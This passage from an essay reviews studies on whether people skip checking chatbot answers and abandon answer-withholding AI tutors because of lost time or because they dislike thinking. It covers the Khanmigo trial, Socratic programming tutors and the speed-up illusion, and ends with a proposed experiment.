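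Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers, including in other tabs. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a Google search for the question. Eighty-two people opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 opened none. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages, so counting clicks on a chatbot's sources can miss nearly all of the checking people do.

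People opened ordinary web pages to check the chatbot about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they seem to have had no cue that an answer was wrong. They were more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, as foraging theory predicts, and much less likely if they generally trusted chatbots. Those who checked everything or nothing may have been following a habit, but people who weigh the expected gain from checking would also make the same choice each time if they always expected the same gain.

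Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more accurate answers. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake, and people who skipped it may have lost little. In a study by Kaiser and colleagues that they describe, chatbot users visited fewer websites than Google users but were just as good at choosing the best of several options. But in another study, on medical questions, people with access to AI checked less and did worse than people without it.

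### Saving time or avoiding thought

Foraging and effort aversion can both explain why someone stops at the first AI answer. A forager stops because the next few minutes are worth more elsewhere, whereas an effort-averse person stops because checking is mentally demanding, even if they have plenty of time. The two explanations predict different behavior when checking is quick but demanding, or slow but easy.

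| Kind of check | Example | Foraging predicts | Effort aversion predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but demanding | Twenty seconds of hard thought about whether one step of a proof follows | People check | People skip it |
| Slow but easy | Four minutes of scrolling through a report to find one number | People skip it | People check |

With the numbers from the earlier example, the quick check gains 1 unit and takes time that would have yielded 0.67 from other work, so the forager gains 0.33 by checking. If the thinking is unpleasant enough to subtract 0.5, the check is no longer worthwhile. The slow check also gains 1 unit but takes time that would have yielded 8, so the forager skips it. But someone who cares only about avoiding thought might welcome its four minutes of scrolling as a break from a difficult essay.

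Most people probably care about both time and effort. The two may be hard to separate in principle if, as in Kurzban's theory, effort is how people experience an opportunity cost. But that theory is about mental control, while foraging theory applies to any use of time, including waiting for a page to load, which takes no mental control.

Studies of clicks can't show which explanation is right, because opening and reading a source takes both time and thought. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) reports that checking took little effort for narrow questions and much more for exploratory ones, but exploratory questions also take longer to check. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. A forager should have disliked the wait more than someone trying only to avoid effort, but participants didn't rate it clearly differently from the other forcing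 designs.

Some people avoid AI answers that look like the easy option. Agarwal and Sen's extension sent all searches by a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many more people left this group than the other two, and some installed another extension that brought back a plain list of links. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction and the quality of the information about a point lower on a five-point scale than people with ordinary Google. A simple aversion to thinking would not predict this, since AI Mode spares users some of the reading. Foraging might predict it, because someone who just wants to reach their bank's website gets there faster from a list. People may also have disliked having their usual search page replaced.

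In an early trial of Yazan and colleagues' study, the search button led to a search engine without AI summaries, and participants abandoned it for Google. They may have preferred AI answers, but Google was also the tool they knew. According to the principle of least effort, familiarity alone could explain the switch.

Changing how a tool presents its sources could help show whether people skip checking AI answers because it takes time or because it takes thought. *To Believe or Not To Believe* compared people checking AI answers against a full document with others who also got either the most relevant passages or an AI-written explanation. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient. With the passages, people didn't have to search but still had to judge whether the answer was right. The explanation replaced some of that judgment and made people worse at noticing wrong answers. *When Should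 I Trust This?* (2026) showed people a similar design for chatbots, in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the source. If people checked much more often with such a panel, that would suggest that the time had deterred them more than the thinking.

For a cleaner test, researchers could vary how long a check takes and how much thought it needs, while keeping its chance of catching an error the same. They could also offer people other paid work at a fixed rate, so that each minute of checking would cost them a known amount in lost pay.

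### What a tool that withholds the answer must offer

A judgment-preserving tool that withholds its first answer makes the user wait for most of the value. Suppose a chatbot still gives 8 units in one minute, and a tutor takes five minutes to get the student to the same answer. A student who uses the chatbot has four minutes left for other work, so they end up with 16 units. The tutor has to provide 16 as well, and if its answer is worth 8, then whatever the student learns along the way must be worth another 8. In general, a forager stays if:

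Value of the tutor's answer + value of what the student learns ≥ value of the chatbot's answer + (extra minutes × value of a minute elsewhere)

A tutor that requires only one extra minute is easier to justify, because the learning then has to be worth 2 units. The tutor can also offer something the chatbot doesn't, such as a more reliable answer or practice for an exam without AI. If switching to the chatbot takes half a minute, the tutor can provide 1 unit less and still keep the student.

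The student also has to expect this value before they receive it. A tutor that gives nothing useful until the fifth minute gives little early sign of its value, and a student who judges it by the first two minutes will leave. The designer could tell the student at the start how long the questions will take, and give them something useful after each one, such as confirmation that the first step is right.

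The value of a minute elsewhere changes from day to day. Suppose a minute is worth 5 units to a student with another assignment due that night, but only 0.2 on a quiet Sunday. For the five-minute tutor, the learning would have to be worth 20 on the busy night but only 0.8 on Sunday. Foraging theory predicts that the student will leave on the busy night and stay on Sunday, even if thinking is equally unpleasant on both days. If the student also leaves on Sunday, when they expect to learn something worth far more than 0.8, effort aversion is a better explanation than lack of time.

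## What students do when an AI tutor will not give the answer

Students who leave a tutor for a chatbot usually do so unobserved. Schools offer the best chance to observe it, because thousands of students there use tutors that coach and can easily switch to chatbots that answer. But a tutor's logs record only what happens inside the tutor, so they don't show whether a student who ignores it is thinking alone, asking a teacher or copying from ChatGPT.

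### The Khanmigo trial

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions and withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in math attended a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and math software.

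In the second year, messages could be matched to exercises for 563 students. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it on only 33% of practice days. The median student messaged it in 14% of all exercise sessions and 17% of those in which they made a mistake, so students were hardly more likely to ask for help when they made a mistake.

| What students sent | Share of messages | Example (paraphrased) |
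|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| A minimal reply or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Something unrelated to math | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that cooperative students also send bare answers when a tutor asks short questions, so these replies are not clear evidence of satisficing. Someone who replies "10, 6" when asked for the sides of a rectangle has done what the tutor wanted. Between 13% and 52% of the messages were perfunctory, depending on how one counts these replies. Requests for the answer are easier to interpret. One student demanded it because they had already got the question wrong and saw nothing to gain from thinking it through again.

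### Why students ignored a tutor one click away

The students still in the remedial program kept practising math, for 42 minutes a week in the fall of the second year and 48 in the spring, while their chats with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week. The exercises take thought too, so ignoring the tutor doesn't necessarily mean avoiding thought. A student who retries a problem alone may think harder than one who asks for a hint, though another may just guess until something works.

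Having to click to open the Khanmigo chat doesn't seem to have put students off. From January 29, 2026, the chat opened automatically soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, even after they made mistakes. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have hidden an effect. Effort aversion could still explain the low use, because students had to answer Khanmigo's questions either way.

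Many students may not have known what to ask. In an interview with Hess (2025), *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?*, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, described many chats in which students replied "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK", but also students who couldn't tell what they needed help with or write a good question about it. One science teacher worked with the class on ways to start a question and printed them on cards for students' desks.

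Khanmigo's suggested prompts should have helped in a similar way, since a student can click "Help me check my answer" without phrasing a question. After most mistakes, students still didn't click one, so trouble with wording can't be the whole explanation. Students also have to realise that a question would help. Working out what you don't understand takes mental effort, so not knowing how to ask is hard to separate from effort aversion. The remedies still differ, because question cards can help a student who doesn't know how to ask but will do little for one who would rather not think about the problem.

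Students may also have decided that talking to Khanmigo wasn't worth it. Among students in the program, those who mastered more skills each week improved more in math. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more did no better. Because students chose how much to chat, this doesn't show that the chats were useless, but it gives little reason to think that students who skipped them missed an obvious benefit.

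Nobody in the trial had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so we can't tell whether students would have talked to it more. Students often neglect educational software that doesn't withhold answers, too. Oreopoulos and Low cite a finding that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program, which students were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Low use is therefore weak evidence that students object to having to think. A better test would randomly assign students to a tutor that coaches or one that gives answers, then compare how often each group asks for help after a mistake.

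### Khan Academy's redesign

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that Khan Academy's AI tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he accepts that students rarely used it. He attributes this to the difficulty of seeking help, made worse by an interface that relied on students to start the interaction. All of Khan Academy's partner districts are due to use a redesigned version in the 2026–27 school year.

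The new Khanmigo asks students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. Khan writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the aim was to make "productive struggle harder to sidestep". Khan has an interest in blaming something that a redesign can fix, and opening the chat window automatically in January made no detectable difference. But asking a student a specific question goes further than opening a window. The redesign should produce more explanations if students mainly had trouble starting a conversation, and mostly more replies like "idk" if they were avoiding effort.

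Chalkbeat describes another experiment in the same district in which students could not ignore the AI tutor. It appeared unprompted, and they could move on only after answering correctly. Students with the tutor worked more slowly than those without it but made fewer mistakes. That is encouraging for supervised classrooms, but students doing homework can close the page.

### Programming students and outside chatbots

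In an experiment reported in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), students rated a question-asking tutor poorly. The 132 students, from an introductory Python course, solved three problems for extra credit. Each got one of four AI tutors at random, none of which was supposed to give complete solutions. Two were Socratic and replied only with questions, while the other two gave brief, direct explanations. One tutor of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had only what the student typed to it.

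| Tutor | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1 to 5) | Messages per problem | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic, sees the student's work | 3.53 | 5.1 | 54 |
| Socratic, doesn't see it | 4.12 | 11.1 | 69 |
| Direct, sees the student's work | 4.27 | 4.1 | 81 |
| Direct, doesn't see it | 4.16 | 4.7 | 126 |

The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.007), but a simple dislike of effort would not predict the pattern. Students gave a lower rating to the Socratic tutor that could see their work than to the one that couldn't, even though they typed less to it. Multiplying the averages gives about 280 characters per problem for the tutor that could see their work and roughly 770 for the other. Typing is a poor measure of thinking, and the researchers didn't measure mental effort. Students may have minded the questions more when the tutor could see their code, which made the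 questions less necessary.

Seven of the 30 students (23%) with the lowest-rated tutor said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15% in the other groups. Only 20 students in the experiment reported this, and the difference between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Of those 20 students, 17 complained of inadequate guidance, four complained of going in circles, and one called the tutor "super rigid".

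These complaints suggest that poor help drove students away. But students might not want to admit in a course survey that they didn't feel like thinking, and anyone who wants a finished solution will find hints inadequate. The experiment probably also missed some students who bypassed the tutor, because Eastwood and colleagues excluded those who never used their assigned tutor, which would include anyone who went straight to ChatGPT.

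### What students say to tutors that ask questions

Students who keep using a tutor can still try to get it to do some of the thinking for them. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* used an AI model to sort 2,874 student messages about one physics problem into 357 categories. The most common category was writing an energy equation (8.3%), and the second most common was asking for the next step.

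The ranking makes students seem more dependent on the tutor than they were, because the analysis split their work with equations into many small categories. Within the 20 most common categories, writing, solving and calculating with equations make up about 26% of all messages, while requests for the next step, a solution, a principle or the right assumptions make up about 9%. Some of the students who made these requests were probably stuck, since a beginner may not know that the problem calls for conservation of energy. The students also worked in groups, so they may have done some of the planning among themselves, and they got extra credit for using the tutor, which gave them a reason to keep sending messages.

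Students seem less willing to answer a tutor's question once they have been helped. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant, used in three computer science courses, that sometimes ended its replies with a follow-up question. Students ignored about 70% of these questions in the two more advanced courses and a little over half in the introductory one. Like the programming students who rarely reflected after getting a hint, they already had the help they wanted. But advanced students may also have found the questions too easy to be worth answering.

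### Modes that students can switch off

When a tutor lets students turn off its restrictions, researchers can measure one kind of bypass. The best data come from *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, in which 885 programming students could press a "See Solution" button on any of three problems. Their instructors had told them they were welcome to use the button. Half never did, 36% used it on one or two problems, and 14% used it on all three.

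Students who pressed the button on every problem averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the others. They may have been less willing to think, or the problems may have been harder for them. Some students blamed deadlines, but those who started on the last day used the button about as often as those who started earlier, and the differences across all starting days were not significant (p = 0.55). This is some evidence that lack of time was not the main reason, though students who start early can still be busy.

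Some students pressed the solution button to check their own work or because they were curious about the AI's solution, rather than to avoid thinking. Students may also have pressed it to get better-informed help, because the solution feature received the problem statement and the tutor that gave hints did not. Many of those who did not press it said they would learn more by solving the problem themselves. Others already had enough help or felt that looking would be cheating, although it was allowed. The three problems together counted for only 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little to lose by doing their own work. Some may also have used ChatGPT instead, which would not appear in the logs.

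The assistant that Liu, Hoang and colleagues studied had a homework mode that gave hints instead of answers, and 54% of conversations took place in it. The system advised students to switch to this mode when they asked homework questions elsewhere, so the figure is not strong support for a restricted mode.

Figures for ChatGPT's study mode would be more useful, since its users can return to direct answers at any time. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many students turn it on or how long they keep it on. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports as many as 70 million self-testing conversations a week on ChatGPT, and the accompanying report found that 58% of those it analysed included the learner's own attempt. Many people evidently choose to do some of the thinking, but OpenAI says its broader analysis of homework can't yet separate productive practice from looking for quick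 answers. ChatGPT also has a newer feature that refuses to do teenagers' homework, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*, though a teenager who wants the answer could still try another chatbot.

Students' use of optional tools also depends on what the course requires. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) found that students used four optional course chatbots mostly at the end of the semester. In a course that built AI into weekly work, students used it more evenly across the semester. The late use of optional chatbots may occur because students have more to gain from thinking when an exam is near, as premise 3 would suggest, but students also have more questions then.

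The instructor in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* built a Socratic tutor and changed the assessment when students bypassed it. Students may use AI to produce their projects, but they have to defend the work in a one-on-one conversation. This gives a student who has copied everything a reason to go back and understand the work, using either the Socratic tutor or the chatbot that wrote it.

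## Other explanations for rejecting these tools, and how to tell them apart

A student who closes a Socratic tutor and opens a chatbot may want to avoid thinking, be in a hurry, or be used to the chatbot. The reason matters to designers, because a faster tutor won't bring back a student who resents being questioned. Several explanations can be true of the same student, and most are compatible with effort aversion. The table pairs each explanation with an observation that effort aversion alone would not predict.

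| Explanation | Why someone would reject the tool | Observation that would favour it over effort aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | The answer arrives later | People object just as much to a delay that requires no thought |
| No visible benefit | Thinking first doesn't seem to improve the answer or teach anything | Once people see that it helps, even those who most dislike thinking come back |
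| Poor help | The questions are irrelevant or lead nowhere | People stay when the questions improve but take as much thought |
| Justified trust | The AI is usually right, so their own thinking adds little | People accept its answers unchecked even when checking takes almost no effort |
| Resentment at being controlled | The tool forces them to do something | People willingly answer the same questions when they can skip them |
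| Habit | They open the tool they usually open | People keep using the tool they started with, even if it is the more demanding one |
| Wrong forecasts | They expect the tool to be slower or harder than it is | People change tools after learning how long each one really takes |

### Time, benefit and the quality of help

Time affects which task people choose in the laboratory, but researchers often fail to separate it from effort. *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading* gives the example of experiments that compare one mouse click with several. Several clicks take more effort and more time, so people who avoid them may only want to finish sooner.

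One of Chen and Gero's designs shows that a tool can frustrate people without requiring them to come up with ideas. It hid the chatbot's response and revealed it for 15 seconds whenever the user moved a slider. Compared with a plain chatbot, this design raised frustration by 7.5 points, while the answer-first design raised it by 2.3. The slider and answer-first designs took people about equally long, so lost time doesn't explain the difference. A dislike of thinking doesn't easily explain it either, since only the answer-first design required a draft. But the slider made people remember what they had read, which also takes mental effort.

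Chen and Gero's participants mainly objected to effort that seemed pointless, such as writing "things for the sake of writing things" to reach a minimum length. One found the Socratic questions "pretty helpful" because they suggested what to think about, but said that repeatedly losing sight of the response made it harder to develop ideas. A general dislike of effort would not explain why the same person welcomed one demand and objected to another. The programming students who turned to outside chatbots mostly complained about inadequate guidance.

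### Resentment at being controlled

Reactance is the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom. Even an easy question could provoke it if people have to answer. The nearest evidence comes from *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), in which people found it slightly more threatening to their self-image when an AI offered help unasked than when it helped on request (2.70 against 2.37). Those who felt more threatened were less willing to adopt it. Effort aversion doesn't easily explain this, because unrequested help saves people the effort of asking. But the AI was offering help, so the result may not apply to a tutor that withholds it.

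*Give Me a Choice* (2024) suggests that an AI can restrict people's options without reducing their sense of autonomy, as long as they keep some choice. If so, a skip button could prevent much of the resentment, even if few people press it.

Researchers rarely test for resentment and effort in the same experiment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested for both with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, answering each one before the AI responded. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the decisions. Among the 115 people who considered themselves most expert, those who had advice withheld later accepted 53% of the AI's advice, compared with 38% for those who had received advice every time. Those who had advice withheld also rated the mental burden lower (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point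 scale).

Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that confident people tire of reconciling the AI's advice with their own judgment. If they are right, avoiding effort can also lead people to reject an AI that always gives advice. But in their analysis, the lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. They found no sign of reactance, since experts the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept its advice later. But counting disagreements tests reactance only indirectly, because people can also resent an AI that agrees with them.

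### The speed-up illusion

People can also choose a tool because they misjudge how much time it will save. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,237 Americans and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists, finding a spelling error and summarizing an article. One group of 401 people predicted how long each task would take them alone and with help from either an AI or a highly intelligent person. The other 836 did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page. After each task, they answered five questions from the NASA-TLX on a 7-point scale.

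People expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, and the other person to save only 17. But the AI didn't shorten completion time overall. People who used it took 58 seconds longer than the first group had predicted, while predictions for working alone were accurate on average. The AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, mainly because its answers were long and hard to follow. A faster model would hardly have helped, since GPT-4o took about three seconds to reply and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers.

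The AI made the tasks feel easier. Average effort ratings fell by 0.61 points on the 7-point scale, and the drop was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Effort and time were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26). People who copied the instructions into the chat instead of writing their own prompt reported slightly less effort, but they didn't finish significantly faster.

The AI saved people effort but not time. If they had known this beforehand, a wish to save time would have given them little reason to prefer the AI, so choosing it would have suggested that they disliked effort. But they mistakenly thought it would save them about a minute. A researcher who looked only at the actual times might conclude that anyone choosing the AI must be avoiding effort, when that person may have been trying to save time.

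Effort aversion may also affect the forecasts. People who agreed more strongly that thinking was not their idea of fun expected the AI to save them more time. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, because a task that feels easy may not feel long.

The study has limits as evidence about tutors. All the tasks could be done in under five minutes, and an AI should save much more time on a full problem set. The analysis also left out wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the AI made people more accurate. The people who did the tasks had to work the way the researchers assigned, so the study can't show what they would have chosen.

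### When people choose AI, and why

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 2,691 people, did offer a choice. In its first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each and could use a chatbot for any of them. They used it on 47% of the tasks, although a separate group had said they would prefer AI on only 33%. On easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. More than a fifth of people used the chatbot to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

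Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But they asked what people would prefer, which is different from what people expect to do. They also counted a single prompt as use, even if someone sent it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

People who chose the AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). They probably turned to it for tasks they found difficult, so the difference doesn't show that the AI made the tasks harder. In the second experiment, the researchers decided at random who used AI, and it lowered effort again. The table compares the results of that experiment with the predictions of a separate group.

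| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Effort working alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on easy tasks people using AI were 10 seconds slower. People correctly predicted how easy the tasks would feel with AI but overestimated how much effort they would take without it. A student might likewise avoid a tutor's questions because they overestimate how tiring the questions are. The student would then be both averse to effort and wrong about how much was needed, and trying a few questions might be enough to change their mind.

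In the third experiment, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, two tasks alone or no tasks at all. They then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone first made no difference compared with doing no tasks, so using AI seems to have caused the gap. It may have started a habit, or it may have changed people's forecasts of how long the tasks would take, since those who had used AI were also less inclined to believe that working alone was faster.

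In the third experiment, people also explained their choices. Many used AI because they thought it would be faster or easier. Others doubted their own ability, wanted to see what it would answer, or used it "because it was there". Those who worked alone often cited saving time and effort too. One "found it easier than using AI", and another said they could do sums in their head faster than they could type a prompt. Others preferred to use their own brains or didn't trust the AI. Yu and colleagues don't report how common each reason was.

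People who want to avoid effort can avoid AI if they think working alone is easier. People who said working alone took more effort were more likely to use AI, but they said this after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

A favourable view of AI may matter more than a dislike of thinking. In the first experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI used it more, while need for cognition made no significant difference (p = 0.50). The attitude questions covered topics such as whether AI would improve the person's life, so they don't directly measure trust in its answers. But in the experiments with unreliable chatbots, which did measure trust, trust also predicted people's behaviour better than need for cognition did.

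### How memory researchers separate the causes

Researchers who study reminders have a similar problem, because people set more reminders than they need. They have made more progress in separating the causes, as described by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*. In their task, people have to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. They earn 10 points for each one they get right from memory, or fewer points if they set reminders. The researchers can calculate how many points a reminder option should offer before it is worth choosing:

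Break-even points = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

If a correct answer from memory earns 10 points, someone who is right 60% of the time from memory and 100% of the time with reminders should use reminders only when a correct answer with them earns at least 6. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found that untrained people switched to reminders at about 5.1 points, although their accuracy implied a break-even point of 6.7. They also underestimated their own memory by 18 percentage points. A second group practised predicting their score and then saw the real one. After five rounds, their switching point was 0.8 points from the best one, compared with 1.6 for the untrained group. Inaccurate predictions therefore seem to explain some of the excess use of reminders, but not all of it.

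Gilbert and colleagues describe separate tests for effort aversion and habit. In the first, people set fewer unnecessary reminders when they earned money for their performance. If they had only misjudged their memory, the money should have made no difference. In the second, people who first had to use one method tended to keep using it once they could choose.

Any excess left after correcting people's forecasts may have causes other than effort aversion. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* points out that people may use reminders to make their results more consistent or to avoid looking stupid. A student could choose a chatbot over an answer-first tutor for the same reasons.

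### The danger of circularity

If researchers infer effort from the choice itself, effort aversion can't explain why people choose a tool, just as it can't explain whether they check AI advice. Researchers could say that a student who leaves a tutor found its questions too much effort, that one who stays expected enough benefit to justify the effort, and that one who gives up on AI found it harder to write prompts than to think.

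Mækelæ and colleagues note that psychologists often infer effort this way, treating an intuitive answer as effortless and an analytical one as effortful. The same problem can be harder to notice when the term is new. *Drag or Traction* proposes that designers differ in "friction disposition", so that some find a demanding AI tool liberating and others find it only a drag. This could be a real difference, but it explains their reactions only if researchers can measure it before the designers try the tool.

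To measure independently how much people dislike effort, researchers would have to observe them making a different choice before they choose a tool. Asking them afterwards how demanding the tool was is not enough, because people who have just rejected it may exaggerate. The measure would also have to keep time and success constant, so that it doesn't count impatience or fear of failure as a dislike of thinking. And it should use the kind of thinking the tool requires, since people who avoid effort in one laboratory task often don't avoid it in another.

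One way to do this is to measure how much extra pay people want for answering tutor-style questions instead of doing an equally long but easy task, with no penalty for wrong answers. *Wagers for work* measured something similar by asking people for the "fair wage" for repeating a task. In two of its three tasks, the wage people asked for was unrelated to how accurate they had just been. But they may still have asked for more because they expected to make mistakes. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* measured people's dislike of effort with a separate discounting task and recorded how much slower they were at the harder option. Researchers could use both measures to predict who will stop using a tutor.

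### The missing experiment

None of the studies of AI tools so far lets people choose freely between direct-answer AI and a judgment-preserving tool while varying thinking and waiting separately. In an experiment that did both, students would work through several weeks of problem sets on a page with two buttons. One would open direct-answer AI, and the other a judgment-preserving tool based on the same model. Both would give the same answer in the end, and students could switch at any time. The judgment-preserving tool would have four versions:

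| | Answer after 20 seconds | Answer after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Little thought | Copy out one sentence of the problem | Copy out a long passage |
| Much thought | Decide whether one step of an argument follows | Work out an answer and give a reason |

The AI's answer would appear only when the time was up, so students couldn't get it sooner by rushing. Nobody would mark what they typed while waiting, which would reduce any fear of failure. Each student would use all four versions, each labeled with what it required and how long it would take.

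Some students would earn 10 cents for each correct final answer, and others $5. The AI would be wrong on one problem in five, so that thinking first could improve a student's results. Before the first session, the researchers would measure how much pay each student wanted for thinking, and ask the students how accurate they thought the AI was and how long they expected each tool to take.

| Explanation | If the tool requires more thought | If the answer takes longer | If a correct answer pays more |
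|---|---|---|---|
| Effort aversion | Many more students choose direct answers | Little change | Fewer choose direct answers over the demanding versions |
| Lost time | Little change | Many more choose direct answers | Fewer choose direct answers if they expect thinking to help |
| Wrong forecasts | Choices follow the effort students expect | Choices follow the time students expect | Choices follow the gain students expect |
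| No visible benefit, or justified trust | Little change, with most choosing direct answers throughout | Little change | Little change |
| Poor help, resentment or habit | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The researchers would need the comparison between thinking and waiting to separate effort aversion from concern about lost time. A larger bonus would not separate the two, because someone in a hurry will also spend longer on a problem that pays more. The explanations in the last two rows would need further tests. To test for resentment, the researchers could give some students a button to skip the question. To test for habit, they could let students use only one of the tools in the first week. If teachers rated the questions for relevance beforehand, the researchers could also compare relevant and irrelevant questions that take equal thought.

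Halfway through the study, researchers could show some students how long each tool had actually taken them, others how often the AI had been wrong, and a third group how much thinking first had improved their scores. The students' later choices would show whether they had misjudged how long the tools would take, trusted the AI or seen no benefit in thinking first.

If each student chose only once, the experiment would need nearly 400 students per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing direct answers. Having students choose repeatedly would reduce that number, but would also give them time to form habits.

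The test would support effort aversion if students avoided the demanding versions more than undemanding ones of the same length, and if the students who had asked for the most pay to think avoided the demanding versions most. Without both results, researchers would have little reason to prefer effort aversion to the other explanations.
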